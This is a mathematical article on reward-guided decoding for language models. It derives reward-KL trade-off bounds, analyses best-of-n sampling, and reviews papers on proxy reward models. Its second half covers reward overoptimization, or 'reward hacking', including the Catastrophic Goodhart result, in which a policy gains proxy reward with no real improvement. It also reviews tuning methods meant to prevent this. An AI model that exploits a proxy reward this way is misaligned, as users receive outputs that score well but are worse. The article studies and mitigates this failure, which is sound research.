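The tails of the reward are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Under this assumption, every policy satisfies

gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL)

The proof needs only the earlier result that J(π) never exceeds β log Z. Written with an arbitrary positive number t in place of 1/β, that result says

E_π[r] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π₀) + K(t)) / t

Subtracting E₀[r] and using the sub-Gaussian condition bounds the gain in expected reward by KL/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

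The bound holds for trained models, guided decoders and best-of-n sampling, so Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't exceed it. Only a base model whose rewards have heavier tails can raise the bound. For sub-gamma tails, which lie between the sub-Gaussian and exponential cases, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

The σ² in the bound can be much larger than the variance in the small-weight law. In the example with one good response in a thousand, the variance is 0.001, but the smallest σ² that satisfies the condition is 0.072. At 2.76 nats, this gives a bound of 0.632, above the true gain of 0.499. In the toy model, the variance and the smallest σ² are both 0.5, so √KL is an upper bound on the gain as well as an approximation to it.

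### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an identity:

gain = β · [KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Averaging log(π*/π₀) under π* gives KL(π* ‖ π₀) = λ · E_π*[r] − log Z, and averaging it under π₀ gives −KL(π₀ ‖ π*) = λ · E₀[r] − log Z. Subtracting the second identity from the first removes log Z, and multiplying by β gives the gain in expected reward.

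In the toy model at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.222 and 0.240 nats, and the gain is their sum, 0.462. At λ = 5 they are 1.306 and 3.627 nats, and the gain is a fifth of their sum, 0.987. The identity makes no assumption about the reward's tails, but it holds only for the tilted policy. For example, it fails for a policy that never produces the poor ending, because KL(π₀ ‖ π) is then infinite while the gain is finite.

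The paper overstates this result when it claims to disprove the √KL scaling that earlier researchers observed, because β changes along the frontier. For normally distributed rewards, both divergences equal λ² · Var₀/2, so their sum is 2 · KL. Multiplying that sum by β = √(Var₀/(2 · KL)) gives √(2 · Var₀ · KL), which is the square-root law. The same scaling holds for any reward at small weights.

The identity rules out √KL as a universal law, since the two divergences can differ greatly. It is consistent with Mroueh's result, which is an upper bound on the gain. In the toy model, the exact gain is 0.462, just below the bound of 0.471.

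### Where the frontier ends, and how prompts share the budget

A reward with a maximum cannot keep growing like a square root. The frontier ends at the highest reward the base model can produce and a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the base model's total probability of the responses with that reward. In the toy model, p is 0.25, so the divergence limit is log 4 = 1.386 nats. Raising λ from 5 to infinity adds only 0.013 to the reward and 0.080 to the divergence.

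For real text, the end is usually far away, because any single long response has a very small base probability.

At a fixed guidance weight λ, KL divergence is larger on prompts whose responses differ more in reward. At small weights, a prompt's divergence is about λ² · Var₀/2, so it grows with the square of the reward's standard deviation. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. At λ = 0.5, the mean reward rises by 0.5 on the first prompt, with a divergence of 0.125 nats, and by 4.5 on the second, with a divergence of 1.125 nats.

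This uneven allocation gives the largest average gain in reward for a given average divergence over prompts. In the example, the average divergence is 0.625 nats and the average gain is 2.5. A divergence of 0.625 nats on each prompt would give an average gain of 2.24, because some of the divergence would go to the prompt with little variation in reward, where it raises reward less than it would on the other.

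### Why best-of-n comes close

Best-of-n sampling has no guidance weight, yet it often lands near the frontier. Give each response a rank u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher. If no single response has a noticeable probability and there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. The highest of n draws has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the base model is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹). The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

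KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence depends on n alone, whatever the scale or shape of the reward.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers had used it as an equality for every model. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the best-of-n policy returns the better output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. At n = 10, the divergence is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.403.

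The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to be drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 50, the error is at most about 0.005 nats. Long texts usually meet the condition, but yes-or-no answers and prompts with one dominant reply don't. Mroueh extends the upper bound on the KL divergence to rewards that give several responses the same score, by comparing the reward with an exponential random variable.

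Whether best-of-n reaches the frontier depends on the distribution of rewards. The tilted policy multiplies a response's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(λr), and best-of-n multiplies it by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The two agree if log u is linear in the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a continuous reward they agree exactly only in this case, where the reward has a maximum and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution.

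Normal rewards don't have this shape, and best-of-n then falls somewhat short. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.

| n | KL | Gain of best-of-n | Highest gain at that KL | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.539 | 1.675 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 94% |

Best-of-n does even better when the goal is to beat the base model in direct comparisons, because then only a response's rank matters. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is at most n/(n + 1). At n = 10 and without ties, it wins 90.9% of comparisons, and no policy with the same divergence can win more than 91.0%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence. In its dialogue experiment with n = 8, best-of-n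 reached a high win rate with little change in average response length, which the reward did not target.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as the text grows longer, best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) samples reaches the same expected reward as the optimal policy with a KL budget of Δ nats. The result assumes that the model draws every token independently from one distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They prove that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the length of the text, tends to zero.

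We can learn little from these theorems about practical values of n. The budget grows in proportion to the length, so the number of samples grows exponentially. The total divergence can also keep growing even if the per-token divergence tends to zero.

Mroueh offers a bound for finite n instead. For rewards between −M and M, the divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy is at most

√(2π) · λM · (exp(2λM) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2)

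As the budget grows, the last factor shrinks but λ has to grow. A divergence of Δ nats requires 2λM to be at least Δ, so the whole expression is at least √(2π) · Δ · sinh(Δ/2), which increases with Δ. At n = 10 this lower limit is 8.2 nats, although best-of-10 is never more than 1.4 nats from the base model. The bound therefore doesn't show that the two policies converge.

### Estimating the frontier before any steering

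A developer can estimate the gain, like the divergence, from the base model's responses alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the gain as a covariance under the base model:

gain = Cov₀(r, exp(λr)/Z)

The second quantity is the factor by which the tilted policy multiplies each response's probability. In the toy model at λ = 1, the factors are 0.289 for the poor ending, 2.138 for the good one and 0.786 for B, and their covariance with the reward is 0.462.

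To estimate the curve for a prompt, a developer samples n responses from the base model and scores each one once. The average of exp(λr) estimates Z, and the sample covariance of r and exp(λr), divided by that estimate, gives the gain in expected reward. The divergence is KL = λ · E_π*[r] − log Z. The developer can reuse the same scores at other values of λ to trace the rest of the curve.

In their tests, the gain typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though large guidance weights needed more. With 10 or 100 samples, the estimated curve was too low and ended too early. It ended early because reweighting n samples can't produce a divergence above log n, as in soft best-of-n. That limit is 4.6 nats for 100 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000.

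The main experiments used 10,000 samples per prompt on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and its base model was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The second was responding safely to BeaverTails, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, and its base model was the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr before preference tuning. The researchers compared the estimated frontier with best-of-n for n up to 10,000 and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores each sampled response against others for the same prompt. The table gives each method's highest gain within the range of the estimated frontier, which ended at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summaries.

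| Method | Gain on safety | Gain on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The two best PPO runs on summaries were too noisy for the main comparison, and the next best reached 0.187. Best-of-n stayed on or near the estimated curve at every divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore call best-of-n almost optimal across the whole range and see a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning.

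The evidence for best-of-n is strongest in the lower and middle parts of the curve. At the far end, the estimated frontier can't exceed the highest reward among the 10,000 samples, which is also the reward best-of-10,000 gets. The two must therefore nearly agree there, even if the true frontier is higher. The KL divergence plotted for best-of-n is also an estimate, from a formula by Beirami and colleagues that uses the base model's probability of the chosen response. They conjecture that the formula's average never understates the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests found no counterexample, but they have no proof.

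The shortfall of PPO and GRPO is too large for these problems to explain, and its cause is less clear. The frontier has a separate optimum for each prompt, while a trained model must approximate all of them with one set of parameters. The sweeps also covered only 13 to 15 settings for each method and task, so better tuning might recover some of the missing reward.

### Every decoder lies on or below the curve

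The inequality behind Mroueh's bound applies to any distribution over responses, however a program produces it. This includes token-by-token decoders, even those whose scores are unrelated to KL penalties. For each t, the inequality gives a straight line that no policy can lie above, and the frontier is the lower envelope of these lines. This frontier also limits the curves that Mudgal and colleagues measured for Controlled Decoding.

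The toy model shows how far below the frontier several approximations fall.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL | Highest reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-value rule, λ = 2 | 1.482 | 0.302 | 1.535 |
| Per-token mixture of two models, m = 2 | 1.679 | 0.511 | 1.682 |
| Reward model that scores the unfinished A at 0, w = 1 | 1.205 | 0.199 | 1.439 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.375 | 0.158 | 1.392 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.680 | 0.525 | 1.690 |

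The per-token mixture reweights tokens and best-of-4 picks among finished responses, but they have almost the same reward and divergence. The decoder with the wrong score for A gets less than half of the reward gain available at its divergence.

A policy that is a small vertical distance from the frontier is also close to the tilted distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, then KL(π ‖ π*) is at most λε, where λ is the weight at which the tilted policy uses the whole budget. For the per-token mixture, ε is 0.003 and λ is 1.67, so the divergence from the optimal policy is at most about 0.005 nats. The bound is looser at larger weights. A reward gap of 0.01 limits the divergence to 0.01 nats at λ = 1 and to 0.1 nats at λ = 10.

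## When the reward model is wrong: true quality as the weight grows

The reward-KL frontier measures reward by the reward model's scores, but the user cares about true quality. Below, r is the proxy reward, the learned score that steers the decoder, and q is the true reward, the quality r is meant to measure. The decoder samples exactly from the base model tilted by exp(λr), so any loss of quality comes from the reward model, not from errors in estimating the soft value.

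### The covariance rule

At weight λ, the expected true reward is a reweighted average over the base model's responses:

E_λ[q] = E₀[q · exp(λr)] / E₀[exp(λr)]

Its derivative with respect to λ is

d E_λ[q] / dλ = E_λ[q · r] − E_λ[q] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(q, r)

The derivative of the expected true reward q with respect to the guidance weight is the covariance of q and the proxy reward r over responses sampled from the guided policy at that weight. If q = r, this covariance is a variance, so the expected true reward never falls as the weight grows. With an imperfect proxy, the covariance can turn negative, and the expected true reward peaks at the weight where the covariance changes from positive to negative. A positive correlation under the base model shows only that a small amount of guidance helps.

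Suppose the toy model's three responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as before, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.8. The reward model correctly scores the poor ending after A lowest, but wrongly scores the good ending above B. With x = exp(λ), the expected true reward is (2x + 0.8x²)/(1 + x)², which peaks at x = 5.

| λ | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
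| 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.462 | 0.821 | 0.048 | 0.222 |
| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 1.667 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.831 | −0.012 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 1.987 | 0.803 | −0.003 | 1.306 |

As λ grows further, the true reward approaches 0.8. A decoder guided by the true reward would reach 0.986 at the peak's divergence of 0.485 nats.

The KL divergence grows at the rate λ · Var_λ(r), so the true reward gained per further nat is

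β · Cov_λ(q, r) / Var_λ(r)

The ratio is the slope of the best straight-line fit of true reward against proxy reward over the policy's responses. At λ = 1 in the toy model, proxy reward rises at a rate of 1 per additional nat of KL, but true reward rises at a rate of only 0.12.

The equation λ = 1/β therefore holds for the proxy but not for the true reward. Suppose a user would give up 0.1 units of true reward to avoid one nat of KL divergence. Setting λ = 1/0.1 = 10 gives a true reward of 0.800 at 1.385 nats, or 0.661 after the penalty, which is less than the base model's 0.700. The best weight for this user is about 1.07, which gives 0.799 after the penalty. This is below 1.61, where true reward peaks, because between the two weights the penalty grows faster than the true reward.

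Similarly, for token-by-token decoders whose scorer doesn't depend on λ, the derivative is the covariance of q with the sum, over all steps, of the chosen token's score minus the policy's average score at that step. The average-value rule produces B half the time at any weight, so its true reward rises from 0.70 towards 0.90 without a peak. At λ = 1 it is 0.852, more than the exact rule ever reaches. The approximation helps here only because it happens to offset the reward model's error.

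### The rise and fall in language models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true reward, trained smaller proxies on its choices, and then optimized against the proxies. With d = √KL, they fitted the gain in true reward with these curves, where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method:

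- best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The tilted distribution produces the best-of-n form under simple assumptions. Suppose the proxy reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ under the base model, and responses with proxy reward r have an average true reward of k₀ + k₁r − k₂r². Tilting then shifts only the mean of the proxy reward, to λσ² = √2 · σ · d, and the true reward changes by

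√2 · k₁σ · d − 2k₂σ² · d²

The loss comes entirely from the curvature k₂. If the true reward were, on average, a linear function of the proxy, guidance would never lower the true reward. The true reward peaks at λ = k₁/(2k₂σ²), so greater curvature means a smaller safe weight.

### The loss caused by a proxy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the loss. Write N = r − q for the proxy's error on a response, and compare policies tilted by the true and proxy rewards at the same λ. The true reward lost by using the proxy is

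Cov₀( q, w · (1 − exp(λN) / E*[exp(λN)]) ), with w = exp(λq) / E₀[exp(λq)]

where E* is the average under the policy tilted by the true reward. The factor w is the correct reweighting, and the term in parentheses distorts it.

In the toy model, N is 1.2 for the good ending and 0 for the other responses. As λ rises from 1 to 5, the factor exp(λN) for the good ending grows from 3.3 to 403, while the loss grows from 0.012 to 0.164. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the proxy's impact increases exponentially as the KL penalty falls. The factor does grow exponentially, but the loss does not, and in this example it never exceeds 0.2. The loss can even be negative. For example, a proxy equal to twice the true reward has the same effect as doubling the weight, so it earns more true reward at the same λ, with a larger divergence.

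The size of the error N matters less than its relationship to true quality q. Suppose N is independent of q under the base model and E₀[exp(λN)] is finite. The weight exp(λr) then splits into exp(λq) · exp(λN), and the second factor doesn't change the distribution of q. The expected true reward is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model at that λ, but the KL divergence from the base model is larger. If q and N are both normal with the same variance, the decoder gets 71% of the gain from a perfect reward model at the same KL divergence, and the expected true reward never falls as λ grows.

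### Averaging several reward models

For rewards between −B and B, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound the loss by

λ · exp(2λB) · (standard deviation of q) · √E₀[N²]

where the standard deviation is under the base model. Averaging reward models reduces the last factor. If n models have independent errors that average to zero on every response, the root-mean-square error of their mean shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the bound on the loss. Four models halve it. The method needs no true-reward labels when the user chooses the weight, only the preference data and computation to train the extra models.

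The bound is loose. In the toy model at λ = 1, it is 1.83, while the actual loss is 0.012. It also grows so quickly with λ that an ensemble gives little formal protection under strong guidance.

The assumption of unbiased errors is the larger problem. Reward models trained on the same preference data can share a mistake, such as scoring long answers too highly, and averaging the models does not remove it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

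Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how correlation between models affects their combined accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Each model's log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed across questions with mean 1 and variance σ², and any two models have correlation η. The best combination of m models is correct with probability Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 2, one model is right 69% of the time, and 16 independent models combined are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, 16 models are right only 82% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise accuracy above 84%.

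Preference data can also leave large errors undetected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, then adding M to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting M from every refusal leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. But guided decoding weighs helpful answers against refusals, so this change multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by exp(2λM). With M = 1 and λ = 3, that is a factor of about 403.

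To fix the offset, they propose collecting the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Comparisons between the groups would also fix it, because the Bradley-Terry model ties each reward gap to a preference probability. The example therefore supports comparing across groups more than it supports replacing the Bradley-Terry model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The independence result fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that E₀[exp(λN)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the exponential reweighting has no finite normalizer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no real gain in true reward.

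Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Suppose also that a policy copies the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only responses whose error is above one million. Such responses have a base probability of 10⁻¹², so the divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²) = 0.028 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 2,000, while the true reward changes by at most 0.001. Raising the error threshold adds more proxy reward and very little divergence, so no KL penalty can prevent the policy from gaining proxy reward with almost no change in true reward.

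The result requires errors with a heavy tail and a true reward without one. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. A limit on response length also makes the number of possible responses finite, so every reward has a maximum and the tilted policy exists. But if the errors have a heavy tail up to that maximum, even a small weight can still select responses with extreme errors.

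### Choosing the weight from true-reward samples

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the weight at which true reward peaks. It describes four patterns as optimization gets stronger: true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. The sign of the covariance between the proxy and true rewards under the base model determines whether true reward rises or falls at first.

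They claim that no other pattern is possible if the true reward is bounded, because its expected value has at most one peak or trough. This is too strong. A counterexample has four responses with proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, base probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.01 : 0.000001, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The expected true reward is 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.83 at λ = 2.3, 0.17 at λ = 6.9 and 0.99 at λ = 13.8. The proof uses a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but the function here changes with the weight. The claim holds for the tilted distribution if the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises.

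HedgeTune, their tuning algorithm, needs a set of base-model responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, estimates the slope of the expected true reward at a trial setting, and searches for the setting where the slope is zero. For a tilted policy, the slope is the covariance. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

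In one of their examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so the best responses are near the 92nd percentile of proxy score. The expected true reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

A weight that multiplies percentiles can't be swapped for one that multiplies raw rewards. To tune a decoder that uses raw rewards, a user can skip the conversion and look for a weight λ at which Cov_λ(q, r) is zero. There may be more than one such weight, so it is safer to compute the true reward over a range of weights, which needs no further labels. But if the decoder only approximates the tilted distribution, the user has to label the decoder's own responses at several weights.

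Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and returns the highest-scoring one. When the proxy reward is a percentile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's at the same expected proxy reward. A user can therefore adjust the Poisson mean much as they would adjust λ.

One controlled experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post, with the proxy's ranking reversed among the top responses. Methods were compared on the chance that the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. Even when only the top 5% were misranked, soft best-of-n with a tuned weight beat ordinary best-of-n on this measure by about 10% from roughly 50 samples onward.

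A more realistic experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were flipped. Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. Some proxies were so poor that the best weight was zero. For others, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large sample counts.

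The main difficulty is getting enough labels. This experiment used true scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, which is feasible with a reward model but not with human judges. Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time step, but they don't test how few labels would be enough. The number of labels per prompt also limits which weights a user can check. With 200 labelled responses to a prompt, the log n limit on reweighted samples is 5.3 nats.

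### Tempering the base model as well

Sharpened logarithmic opinion pooling (SLOP), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adjusts a second number, the exponent α on the base model's probabilities:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp(λr(y))

This is the power distribution tilted by the reward. A larger α favours responses that have high probability under the base model, and α = 1 gives the usual tilted distribution.

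In the toy model, B is truly the best response and also the most likely under the base model. At λ = 1, raising α from 1 to 3 raises the true reward from 0.821 to 0.918 and lowers the KL divergence from 0.222 to 0.193 nats. If the proxy were correct, the same change would lower the reward from 1.462 to 1.212. Tempering therefore helps only when the base model's confidence reflects something about quality that the reward model misses.

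The method extends to any number of models, each with its own weight, which can be negative. To calibrate the weights, the user draws candidate responses to some prompts, scores them with every model and labels them with the true reward. The program then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase the average true reward of soft best-of-n, with an optional penalty on large weights. By the covariance rule, the gradient for each weight is the covariance of the true reward with that model's score among the candidates, averaged over prompts.

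Wang and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model of adjustable accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Each question had at most five answers, so they could sample the distribution exactly. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. The vision-language model alone was right 63.4% of the time. When the reward model's accuracy was 40% or lower, about the level of guessing, tuning restricted to non-negative values of the weight λ set it to zero. They describe this restricted version as essentially HedgeTune. With negative weights allowed, the method treated the bad reward model's preferences as evidence against the answers it favoured, and accuracy rose above the restricted version's.

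The other experiment combined four small language models on grade-school mathematics problems, without a separate reward model. One model generated up to 200 candidates per problem, and the others helped choose among them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates.

| Model that wrote the candidates | One sample | Strongest best-of-n variant | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
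|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among many candidates, which best-of-n also does. Calibrated weights improved the weaker models by at most about 3 points and did not improve the strongest. The scores were average log-probabilities per token, to avoid favouring short answers, so the exponents differ from those in the formula above.

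Calibration again used 200 problems with 200 candidates each, which requires 40,000 true-reward labels. A program can produce these from 200 reference answers, but for qualities without an answer key, such as helpfulness, people or a stronger reward model would have to judge the candidates. The same weights then apply to every prompt, so the calibration prompts need to resemble those used in decoding.
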